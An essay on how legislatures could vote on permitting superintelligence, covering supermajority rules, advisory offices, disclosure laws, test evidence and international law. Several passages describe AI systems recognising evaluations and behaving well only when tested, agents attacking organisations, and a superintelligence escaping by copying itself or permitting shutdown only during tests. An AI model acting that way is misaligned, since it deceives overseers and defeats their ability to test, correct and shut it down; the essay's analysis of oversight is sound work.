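If each vote has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, requiring a second vote cuts wrongful approvals from 20% to 4% but raises wrongful refusals from 20% to 36%. This is worthwhile if a wrongful approval is far worse than a wrongful refusal. If the second vote would repeat the errors of the first, it adds nothing, so the statute has to ensure that something changes between the votes. An election changes some of the members, but often not the party leaders they follow. New tests by a different team would probably do more to prevent repeated errors.

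A company can apply again after a refusal, which makes wrongful refusals less harmful but also lets a company with a dangerous system keep applying. If each application has an independent 4% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of ten is approved is about 34%. The statute should therefore set a minimum gap between applications and require new safety evidence each time.

### How stricter rules have worked

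Several legislatures already follow stricter rules, mostly for changing a constitution.

| Place | Decision | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, until 31 March 2027 | Constitutional amendment | Two identical decisions by simple majority, with an election between them |
| Sweden, from 1 April 2027 | Constitutional amendment | Yes votes from half of all members, an election, then two-thirds of all members |
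| Norway | Constitutional amendment | A proposal in one term, an election, then two-thirds of those voting |
| Finland | Constitutional amendment | A simple majority, an election, then two-thirds of those voting |
| Hawaii | Nuclear fission plant or disposal of radioactive material | Two-thirds of each house |

The Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026) explains that Sweden's parliament votes twice on constitutional amendments to protect democracy and give time for reflection. The members elected between the two votes can only adopt or reject the earlier text. On 11 November 2026, two months after an election, they voted on several amendments and passed them all (Johansson, *Ja till ändring av grundlagen*, 2026). One made abortion a constitutional right. The first vote on it was on 20 May (Riksdag, *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association*,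 2026), so the pause for reflection lasted less than six months.

The second vote may still matter despite these approvals, because parties may avoid proposing amendments that would fail it. But the election is a weak check if voters hardly think about the pending amendment. A third of the members of Sweden's parliament can force a referendum on an amendment, held with the election, but they have never done so.

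Sweden has decided that two simple majorities are not enough. Its parliament gave final approval to the two-thirds rule on 4 November, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2026). At least 243 of the 349 members voted yes, more than the 233 the new rule will require. The Sweden Democrats voted against it. In an earlier motion, Rubbestad's *med anledning av prop. 2024/25:165*, they had asked the government to work out which provisions were central enough to need a supermajority. Political scientists at Stockholms universitet also opposed applying the rule to every amendment. A superintelligence statute would largely avoid this objection because it would cover only one kind of decision.

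The journalists' association Publicistklubben (2023) complained that the inquiry's proposed reform would still let a government rush an amendment through by calling an extra election. A government could get around a superintelligence law in the same way, so the statute should also set a minimum number of months between the votes.

Norway's parliament requires an election before it votes on a constitutional amendment, so that voters can "affect the outcome", according to the Storting's *Amendments to the Constitution*. On 3 February 2026 it considered four proposals, including one to abolish the monarchy, and adopted none of them. The Storting's *Consideration of proposed amendments to the Constitution* (2026) adds that two-thirds of the 169 members must be present and voting. Because an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast, as few as 76 members, or 45%, could pass one. A superintelligence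 statute should instead require the approval of a set share of all members, as Sweden's new rule does.

Norway's monarchy would probably have survived without the two-thirds rule, since ConstitutionNet reports that legislators voted overwhelmingly to keep it. The rule still allows some changes, such as the May 2024 constitutional amendment on the judiciary. Norway required a higher threshold, three-quarters, when it decided in 1992 to join the European Economic Area, which extends the European Union's single market to some countries outside the union. That vote passed by 130 to 35, six more yes votes than necessary.

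Finland lets its parliament skip the usual wait for an election if five-sixths of those voting agree that a matter is urgent. In July 2024 the government used this rule to pass a temporary law that let border guards turn away asylum seekers. The vote was 167 to 31, two more than the government needed. The threshold forced it to win over opposition members but did not stop the law, which most of the legal experts who advised Parliament thought broke human rights obligations. Even five-sixths of a parliament may agree within weeks in a security emergency, and a government could describe a race to superintelligence as one.

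### Hawaii's untested vote

Hawaii's rule is closest to an authorization vote on superintelligence, because it applies to building something. Voters added it to the state constitution in 1978, with 65% in favour, according to Ballotpedia's *Hawaii Restrictions on Nuclear Energy, Amendment 26 (1978)*. Civil Beat's *Caldwell* (2010) explained that the legislature could still approve a nuclear plant, correcting a candidate for mayor who had made the common mistake of calling the rule a ban.

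The legislature appears never to have voted on a nuclear plant, so there is no record of the rule blocking or changing such a decision. The rule may have discouraged companies from asking for approval, but they had other reasons not to. The Hawaiʻi State Energy Office's *Advanced Nuclear Power Technologies in Hawai‘i* (2025) explains that a conventional reactor would be far too large for an island's electricity grid. The office also advised against changing the constitution until advanced reactors were operating commercially on the mainland. A 2024 bill to repeal the clause never got a committee hearing.

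Supporters of a nuclear plant could also remove the two-thirds requirement by amending the constitution. Hawaii's legislature can propose an amendment by simple majorities in two successive sessions, and voters then decide whether to adopt it. A simple majority could therefore remove the clause only if it lasted through both sessions and the public agreed. It would be good to require the same before superintelligence may be built.

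### Objections to giving a minority a veto

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules give members unequal power, because those who defend existing law need fewer votes. Such rules also let a few people block a large majority. The Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution, which would have guaranteed equality between the sexes, fell three states short of the 38 it needed by 1982. Seven more votes in three state senates would have been enough. In British Columbia in 2005, nearly 58% of voters supported a new electoral system, but the rules required 60%.

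Schwartzberg prefers to slow majorities down with delay and further debate. Two simple majority votes with a gap between them would largely meet her objection, because a majority that still wanted superintelligence after seeing the new evidence could approve it.

Jeremy Waldron objects to the idea that a legislature binds itself for its own good, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Ulysses knew what he would want once the danger had passed, but legislators disagree about whether the danger exists at all, so a majority that sets a two-thirds rule is mostly binding its opponents. This objection is strong against fixing policies that later majorities could otherwise change. It is weaker here because approving superintelligence might take the decision away from every later majority, while a stricter rule keeps it open.

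Philosophers also dispute which rule needs a justification. Ganghof argues that if democracy starts from equality, and people reasonably disagree about reasons to depart from it, majority rule should be the default. Ganghof was answering the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who preferred supermajorities. A supermajority rule limited to one irreversible decision is easier to defend than Gaus's general preference, but people who think superintelligence is safe will still reject the reason for it.

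Goodin and List (2006), in *Special majorities rationalized*, suggest a different answer to the objection that supermajority rules favour existing law. Each side could need, say, 60% to win, so a vote of 55 to 45 would leave the question undecided. They propose that courts might sometimes resolve such cases. With superintelligence, somebody would still have to decide whether a company could build in the meantime, and if it could not, the rule would again favour the ban.

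Legislators who can block approval can also trade their votes for favors. If a company is two votes short of two-thirds, the last two members can demand a factory or a tax break for their districts. Their votes would then not be evidence that the system is safe. Requiring a vote on the approval as a separate text would make such deals harder, but not impossible, to hide.

Waiting for an election between the two votes can also take too long. A company that applied just after a British election might wait nearly five years for the next one, and on current forecasts a foreign rival could build superintelligence long before then. A fixed gap of six months between votes, with new tests, would keep most of the benefit of a second vote. The public would lose its chance to replace members before that vote, but the statute could add a referendum to give voters a say.

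Most bills already need 60 votes to end debate in the U.S. Senate, a supermajority rule that drafters could easily overlook. Because no federal law bans superintelligence, the rule now helps companies that want to build it, since 41 senators can block a ban. If Congress passed a ban, the rule would make it harder to lift. But an expedited procedure like the one Congress used for Yucca Mountain limits debate, so a resolution of approval could pass with 51 votes. A statute that borrowed this procedure to guarantee a vote would also make approval easier, unless it raised the threshold.

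### Can a legislature bind its successors?

Britain's Parliament tried to bind later ones in 2011, when it passed a law that allowed an early election only if two-thirds of all MPs voted for one or the government lost a vote of confidence. In September and October 2019, Boris Johnson asked the Commons for an election three times. Each time, more MPs voted for it than against, but fewer than two-thirds of all MPs supported it. The government then introduced a bill that set an election date despite the 2011 law. The bill needed only a simple majority, and the Commons passed it by 438 votes to 20 the day after the third failed vote.

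If Britain passed a law requiring a two-thirds vote in Parliament before superintelligence may be built, a later Parliament could normally repeal it by simple majority. Some judges suggested in 2005 that Parliament might be able to bind later Parliaments to a particular procedure for passing laws, but no court has enforced such a limit on Parliament.

The requirement would still have some value. Such a requirement delayed Johnson's election by about eight weeks, and a government that wanted to remove it would have to introduce a bill and defend it openly in both Houses. How much protection that gives depends on how embarrassed the government would be.

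Congress cannot bind its successors by statute either, and each house can change its own procedures. The House of Representatives has at times required a three-fifths majority to raise income tax rates, but a simple majority can waive that rule and has done so. A firm requirement would need a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both houses and 38 states. Sweden can bind its later parliaments more firmly because its new rule is part of the constitution. After April 2027, members who want to return to simple majorities will need a two-thirds vote.

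### Hard to start, easy to stop

In November 2026, Sweden adopted another kind of rule, which lets its parliament give the government special lawmaking powers in a serious peacetime crisis from 1 January 2027. The Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändring om stärkt konstitutionell beredskap* (2026) explains that a supermajority must grant these powers and parliament can take them back at any time. Johansson reports that critics still fear abuse. A superintelligence law could follow the same pattern, requiring a two-thirds vote to start building and a simple majority to stop.

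American drafters could easily make permission to build superintelligence harder to withdraw than to grant, without meaning to. Withdrawing it would normally require a new law. If the President vetoed the bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto, even though simple majorities had been enough to grant the permission.

A sunset clause avoids this problem. If each permission expires after a year, the company needs a new law to continue, and either house can stop the project by declining to pass one. The clause has to apply to the permission, unlike the sunset in S. 2938, which applies to the testing programme. Renewal can become routine, as it has with the American ban on modified embryos, so the statute should require a new safety report before each renewal.

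All these ways of stopping are most useful before the system is finished. Training takes months, and if the legislature sees a bad test result during that time, it can order the company to switch off its machines. Once a superintelligence exists, it may have copied itself to computers that nobody can find, or a foreign government may have stolen it. Hospitals and armies might depend on it too heavily to give it up.

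How strict the first vote should be therefore depends on how reliably people could shut the system down. In the earlier calculation, a wrongful approval was 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and the Senate needed a vote of 62 to 38. If a shutdown prevented the harm 95% of the time, a wrongful approval would be only five times as bad on average, and 55 to 45 would be enough. A developer could try to prove that figure by repeatedly shutting down weaker systems, but a superintelligence might recognise tests and allow a shutdown only during them.

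## Could legislators know enough to decide?

A developer that wants permission to build a superintelligence will present evidence that it can control the system and shut it down. Legislators would need both the right to see that evidence and advisers who can judge it, because neither is much use alone. Before the Iraq war, senators could read the full intelligence estimate, but hardly any did. Today, many scientists who could assess an AI company's safety claims cannot see the company's data.

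### The technical office that Congress closed

Congress used to have its own technical staff. A 1972 law created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which opened in 1974. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw it and chose its subjects from committees' requests. For each study, the staff recruited a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the result, then sent drafts for review. A full study usually took one to two years. The reports compared options without recommending one, which helped the office keep the trust of both parties. By 1995 it had published about 750 reports. It employed about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year, or more than $45 million in today's money.

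The 1984 paper on missile defence in space from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a useful model, because it assessed claims about a system nobody had built. President Reagan wanted a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, studied the plans for OTA with access to classified material and concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to be the basis of national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA had outside experts review it and then stood by it. Congress went on funding the research, though usually with less money than Reagan wanted.

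A 1983 report on lie detectors probably had more effect on the law. OTA found little scientific evidence that the machines worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them.

Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lost its funding the following September. This saved about 1% of the legislative branch's budget. Critics also complained that OTA duplicated other agencies' work, leaned left and delivered reports too late for the votes they were meant to inform. Late reports would be a serious problem for AI, since a two-year study could describe models that companies had already replaced several times.

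Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, tried several times to persuade colleagues to do this. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million, but the final budget left it out.

### Who advises legislators now?

Three existing bodies advise legislators on science and technology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) dates from 1989, and the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) from 1990.

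| Body | Who chooses its subjects | Staff | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's science team | Mostly committees of Congress | More than 100 | Studies of how companies train generative AI and of its effects, and a short briefing on AI agents |
| POST | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | About 20, plus doctoral students on placements | Short, externally reviewed briefings on AI and policy |
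| TAB | The Bundestag's research committee | About a dozen researchers | Studies including one on ChatGPT |

TAB produced its ChatGPT study in about two months in 2023, so a technical office can work quickly. But these bodies mainly review published research and interview experts, and none routinely tests the most advanced models. GAO can demand records from federal agencies but has little power over private companies.

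British MPs can also use the House of Commons Library. Its briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) explains the dispute over whether superintelligence is possible and whether anyone could control it. The briefing is a good introduction for new members, but it would not help them judge whether a developer's shutdown tests were sound.

A legislature would struggle to hire people who know enough to advise it on superintelligence. AI companies pay far more than parliaments, and the best-informed advisers may have worked for a company or hope to. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called it a clear conflict of interest that a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister had taken a role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public research funder. A technical office for the legislature would need strict rules on shares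 and later employment, and salaries high enough that good people would accept those rules.

### Does advice change votes?

Experiments suggest that giving officials information and expert help can change what they do. Adam Zelizer found that when staff briefed randomly chosen members of an American state legislature on particular bills, those members were more likely to cosponsor them. In a trial by Max Crowley and colleagues, congressional offices that received help from researchers introduced more bills that drew on research. In Brazil, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters increase tax payments, and their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send them.

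None of these experiments measured final votes on a subject that divides powerful interests. Few politicians have strong feelings about reminder letters, whereas party leaders, donors and the White House would all pressure members on superintelligence. Advice would probably influence members most before they had taken a public position. The experiments also show that politicians used the evidence, but not that it always improved their decisions.

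### What developers have to disclose

California's main law on advanced AI has been in force since January 2026. It requires the most of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model they release. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may remove trade secrets from the published documents if they describe what they removed and why, but they must keep the full version for five years.

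New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power. Companies must assess and reduce the serious risks of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask for the source code.

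Britain has no such law. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release by agreement with developers, who sometimes provide versions with the safeguards switched off. *USA* (2026), a UK Parliament written answer of 3 December, confirms that this testing continues. But a company could stop cooperating at any time. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Onwurah asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

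| Arrangement | What officials can obtain | What legislators would see |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Published documents and anonymised incident figures |
| New York, from 2027 | Incident reports and safety documents | Published documents and officials' reports |
| EU | Documents, the model and its source code | Whatever the Commission publishes |
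| UK today | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | Whatever the institute publishes |
| S. 2938 | Code, training data and model weights | A yearly plan that summarises the results |
| ControlAI's draft | Records, and the system itself for testing | High-level conclusions at most |

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, would give federal testers the most access to a company's files, including a system's code and its model weights, the numbers it learns in training. With these, testers could run a copy of the system and examine its inner workings as well as question it. The bill also provides for classified tests and, where feasible, blind tests and assessments by outsiders. But Congress would receive only the yearly plan, so members could vote on a system without having seen its test results.

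ControlAI's British draft relies more on surprise. An inspector could enter a company's premises, copy its records and operate its systems. The inspector could also forbid the company to watch the tests or keep the results, which would make it harder to train a system to pass them next time. The secrecy also means that ministers could disclose only high-level conclusions.

Under the draft, the Intelligence and Security Committee, nine MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies, would receive the government's confidential emergency plans but not test results. A separate clause allows inspection findings to be used only to enforce the Act, which might prevent officials from showing them to the committee. The yearly international report can have a secret annex, which ministers may share with foreign governments, but the draft does not require them to give it to any committee of Parliament.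 A drafter who wanted Parliament to vote would have to rewrite all three provisions.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's study of research at Anthropic in 2026 shows that an evaluator can get a lot of access without legal powers, though little of the evidence may then reach anyone else. METR's team spent eleven weeks on the study, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

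Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its arrangement with METR as "employee-like access". According to a list quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR could see how much computing power went into each kind of training, how unreleased models scored and what the company forecast for a future model. METR used this evidence to estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

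Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company was removing confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

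The redactions matter because, as METR acknowledges, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. For example, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgment that none of them would prevent further acceleration. Even some METR employees had to do the same, including Cotra (2026), who had not seen the unredacted version when commenting on the study in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

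Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on 27 November. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) called the missing material commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish material does not justify keeping it from a committee that has to scrutinise it.

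Byrne has the better argument, because information that stays inside a committee does not help a rival developer. Anthropic could fairly worry about leaks, since an ordinary select committee is not set up to guard industrial secrets, but the two sides could address that concern with a secure reading room and a short list of readers.

The committee could also order the company to produce the report, though such orders are hard to enforce. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents by sending an official to the London hotel of a visiting American businessman who had copies with him. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666, so a company that kept its papers abroad would mostly risk embarrassment. Congress has stronger powers, and Mowshowitz backed a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

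### When a system knows it is being tested

Access to test results helps only if a system behaves in tests as it would in real use, and a system that can recognize a test might not. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave AI models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people.

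Newer models show more signs of recognising when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) replayed a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor.

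The better behaviour might be genuine, or the models might behave well because they suspect a test. In 2025, when Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals associated with being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of their tests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can also hardly tell whether a company has made a model safer or simply trained it to do well on the safety tests.

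Suppose half the systems that developers submit are dangerous, and safe systems always pass the tests. Suppose also that a dangerous system misbehaves in 80% of the tests it mistakes for real use and in none of the tests it recognises.

| Tests | Chance that a dangerous system passes | Chance that a system that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One test, which it cannot recognise | 20% | 17% |
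| One test, with a 75% chance that it recognises it | 80% | 44% |
| Ten tests, each with a separate 75% chance | 11% | 10% |
| Ten tests with the same clue, which it has a 75% chance of noticing | 75% | 43% |

In the last row, legislators learn almost nothing more from ten clean results than from one. A developer could truthfully report that its system had passed every test, and they would still have little reason to feel reassured. They should ask how the tests differed, how often the system suspected it was being tested, and how it behaved when it showed no suspicion. Because a system may recognise a test without giving any sign, inspectors also need to examine its internal workings, which is a good reason to give them the weights.

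### An evidence file for the vote

A statute could require a standard file on each system and start the countdown to the vote only when the file was complete. A file with five parts would cover most of what legislators need to know.

| Part | Who prepares it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The developer | The public, apart from approved redactions |
| Independent critique | Testers chosen by the legislature's technical office | The public, apart from approved redactions |
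| Public summary | The technical office | Everyone |
| Classified annex | The developer and the testers | Members and cleared staff |
| Statement of uncertainty | The technical office, including any dissent | Everyone |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring one for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. This makes the operator explain why an accident will not happen, instead of leaving inspectors to find the faults.

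Cotra doubts that AI companies are ready for this, because their present safety claims are too vague to verify and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control. Cotra thinks investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence, as scientists do. A superintelligence statute could partly meet this objection by listing the questions a safety case must answer, such as how the developer would detect an escape and whether a shutdown had ever failed. If nobody yet knew how to answer them, the file would be incomplete and the ban would stay in force.

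METR's earlier reviews show how independent critics could help legislators. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought this was weak evidence about overall risk because of the survey's small sample, broad questions and framing. A member of Congress would probably not have noticed these weaknesses. Reviewers can also compare the secret version of a document with the public one, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

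These reviews depended on the company's cooperation, and METR warned in 2025 that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game them. Anthropic itself wants evaluators to be expert and financially independent. Evaluators informing a vote would also need legal powers and public funding, perhaps from a fee that every applicant pays. The developer should not have the final say on redactions. When METR reported on risks at four companies earlier in 2026, each company could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, though METR said none had editorial control. A judge or a security official could make those decisions instead, under a rule that commercial embarrassment does not justify secrecy.

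The public summary must be as uncertain as the evidence, and the public version of Anthropic's August report was not. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more about the speed-up from AI than "less than two".

METR's study is a good model for stating uncertainty. METR disclosed that reasonable changes to its method could move its benchmark estimate of 1.9 anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. A file on superintelligence should likewise give a range for the chance of losing control, explain what would change the estimate and name any reviewer who disagreed. Legislators could then decide whether to accept the highest chance that the experts considered plausible.

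### How much can stay secret?

Some secrecy makes the public safer. If a developer published its training methods, a less careful rival could copy them and build a superintelligence sooner. Criminals could use a detailed account of a system's hacking skills. Published tests would soon be useless because companies could train systems to pass them.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Cotra argues that open evidence lets companies learn from one another, brings in scientists who do not profit from speed, and shows which evaluators are competent. The last benefit matters most for a vote. If a panel of experts announced that a system was safe without publishing its evidence, members could not tell whether the investigation had been rigorous or lenient, and voters could not judge whether their member had been careless.

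Showing the secret evidence to a small committee would help, but the other members would still have to trust their colleagues' account of it. Every member should be able to read the test results in a secure room, with help from cleared staff. Engineering details that would let someone reproduce the system could go to a smaller group. Giving more people access would raise the risk of a leak, but leaked test results would do much less damage than leaked model weights.

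A statute could also let members use classified findings to refuse permission, but require the public file alone to be strong enough to support approval. The technical office would state before the vote whether the file met that standard.

This rule could block a safe system if the proof of its safety were a trade secret. The developer could avoid that by publishing the proof, though it would lose some of its advantage over competitors. That seems fair to ask of a developer that wants permission to put everyone else at risk. The case is harder if others could learn from the proof how to build a superintelligence. The legislature would then have to refuse permission or wait for the testers to find a way to demonstrate safety without revealing the method.

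## Can one country's legislature authorize a risk to the whole world?

About one person in 25 lives in the United States. If Congress permitted a superintelligence and it escaped control, most of its victims could be people who had never been able to vote in a congressional election. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes reports that AI agents from American laboratories have already attacked government bodies in Australia and Canada.

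Members of Congress would share the danger, so they would have a selfish reason to be careful. They might still accept too much risk, because the average American could gain much more than the average foreigner. Suppose superintelligence brings a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which everyone on Earth would lose 100 units, an expected loss of 10 each, and an average gain of 20 for each American and 2 for everybody else. Americans would then have a net gain of 10 each and foreigners a net loss of 8, and the average person in the world would lose about 7. Congress could serve its constituents faithfully and still leave the world worse off. Sharing the gains more evenly would reduce the conflict, but foreigners could still object that they had not been consulted.

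### Who should have a say?

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a broad version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Who is affected depends on what the voters choose, so nobody can list those people before the vote. Goodin therefore included everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome, which would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

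Unlike a town's parking rules, a danger that would reach everyone is a natural subject for a worldwide vote, but no world electorate exists. Goodin suggested that if outsiders cannot vote, the law should limit what voters may do to them or make the voters pay compensation. Compensation would be useless if a catastrophe left nobody to pay or receive it.

The all-subjected principle is narrower and gives a say only to people whom a government coerces. Arash Abizadeh used it in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) to argue that foreigners should have a say in a country's border controls, since border guards use force against them too. Strangely, the principle gives a farmer in Kenya no say in a law that lets a California company build superintelligence, because the law doesn't coerce him, even though the system might kill him. A defender of the principle could reply that an escaped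 superintelligence would rule over the farmer, but then the system would be coercing him, and Congress would only have made that possible.

In *Democracy's Domain* (2009), David Miller defends national democracy, arguing that democracy works best among people who trust one another and share an identity, because majorities then restrain themselves and losers accept defeat. He thinks outsiders' interests should count, but that being affected by a decision does not by itself entitle a person to vote on it. He also thinks states must respect foreigners' basic rights. His argument therefore supports leaving American policy to Americans, but it does not entitle them to risk foreigners' lives.

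| Principle | If Congress permits superintelligence | If Congress refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All-affected | Everyone in danger should have had a say | So should everyone who would have benefited |
| All-subjected | Foreigners have no claim, because the law orders them to do nothing | People under the ban have a claim, including foreigners if America enforces it abroad |
| National democracy | Americans decide, but must respect foreigners' basic rights | Americans decide |

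Congress's authority to forbid superintelligence at home is much easier to defend than its authority to expose other countries to it. The all-affected principle seems to treat the two choices alike, because a refusal also affects a patient in Kenya whom superintelligence might have cured. But a country has a stronger duty not to endanger foreigners than to invent things for them. A refusal also leaves other countries free to decide for themselves, and a later Congress can reverse it. The difference would shrink if good evidence showed that a system was safe and would save millions of lives.

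A legislature's refusal is harder to defend when its country enforces it abroad. In a 2010 reply to Abizadeh, Miller argued that keeping people out of one country is usually not coercion, because it leaves them other options. By the same reasoning, refusing to sell a country AI chips does not coerce it if it can make its own, but threatening to bomb its data centers plainly would.

### What does international law add?

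International law limits what a state may allow on its territory, though it gives foreigners no vote. In the best-known case, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It required Canada to pay damages and the smelter to control its emissions.

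After mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, ruled in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that the duty to prevent cross-border harm extends to the climate. Under the opinion, states must take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and a state can be responsible if it fails to regulate private companies. The opinion is not binding, and lawyers could apply it to AI only by analogy. But the same reasoning would make it hard for the United States to blame a private laboratory for a disaster, especially if Congress had expressly permitted the project.

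The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote more detailed rules in 2001. They cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, which fits superintelligence well. The state where the activity would take place should assess the risk, notify the countries in danger and consult them. If they cannot agree, the state may still allow the activity, provided it takes the other countries' interests into account. These rules are not a treaty. They also cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, so states might dispute whether they apply to a system that spread through computer networks.

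The Espoo Convention of 1991 binds its members, most of them European, to similar duties. Before approving certain large projects, a government must assess their effects on other countries, notify the countries concerned and allow the public there to comment. It must consider the comments but need not follow them. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain had broken these rules by approving the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant without notifying other countries, but construction continued. The convention's list of projects does not include AI. China is not a member, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

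Courts have also been reluctant to stop a project because a government skipped these steps. Uruguay approved a pulp mill on a river it shares with Argentina without properly notifying the two countries' river commission. In 2010 the ICJ ruled that this was a breach, but it did not find that the mill had caused unlawful pollution, and it let the mill keep running.

Cross-border law works best when a court can measure the damage and order payment. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. With superintelligence, other countries would need to stop the project in advance, which is much harder. In 1973 the International Court of Justice told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia, but France tested again that summer and the next. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general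 jurisdiction, so another country would struggle even to bring a case.

A breach of international law would not invalidate the vote at home. American courts apply a clear new statute even if it conflicts with an earlier treaty, so Congress could authorize a project that was legal under American law but violated international law.

### Does refusal only move the work elsewhere?

Foreigners gain little from one country's refusal to build a system if another country then builds it. The British government made a similar argument in September 2026. Peers wanted an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Cabinet Office answered that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. A spokesperson said that blocking models in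 Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.

Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought the shut-off power would do little to protect Britain from superintelligences built in America. Both points are good reasons not to rely on a national shut-off power, but weaker reasons to have none, since it might still limit the damage from a model attacking British hospitals.

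The argument does not show that Britain should permit superintelligence at home. In late September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had effectively banned it already, because copyright law made training a leading language model illegal and the country lacked the power and data centers. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought this overstated the law. A company that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is probably not committing a crime. Copyright law is also limited by territory. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim over how an image generator was trained because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

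American companies lead the field, and a rival could overtake them during a ban, which makes President Trump's argument that whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins harder to dismiss. But whether a rival's willingness to build justifies building first depends on how dangerous each country's system would be and whether an American system would prevent a Chinese one.

Suppose an American superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a Chinese one has a 20% chance. In the last column below, China is equally likely to build one whether the United States has built one successfully or refused to build one.

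| Chance that China builds | Risk if America refuses | Risk if America builds and this stops China | Risk if America builds and this does not stop China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 28% |

On these invented figures, building first reduces the risk only if it stops China from building and China would otherwise be more likely than not to build. Someone who fears Chinese domination as well as loss of control would count domination as a further risk of refusing to build, which strengthens Trump's case. But using a superintelligence to stop China might start a war, and that risk counts against building.

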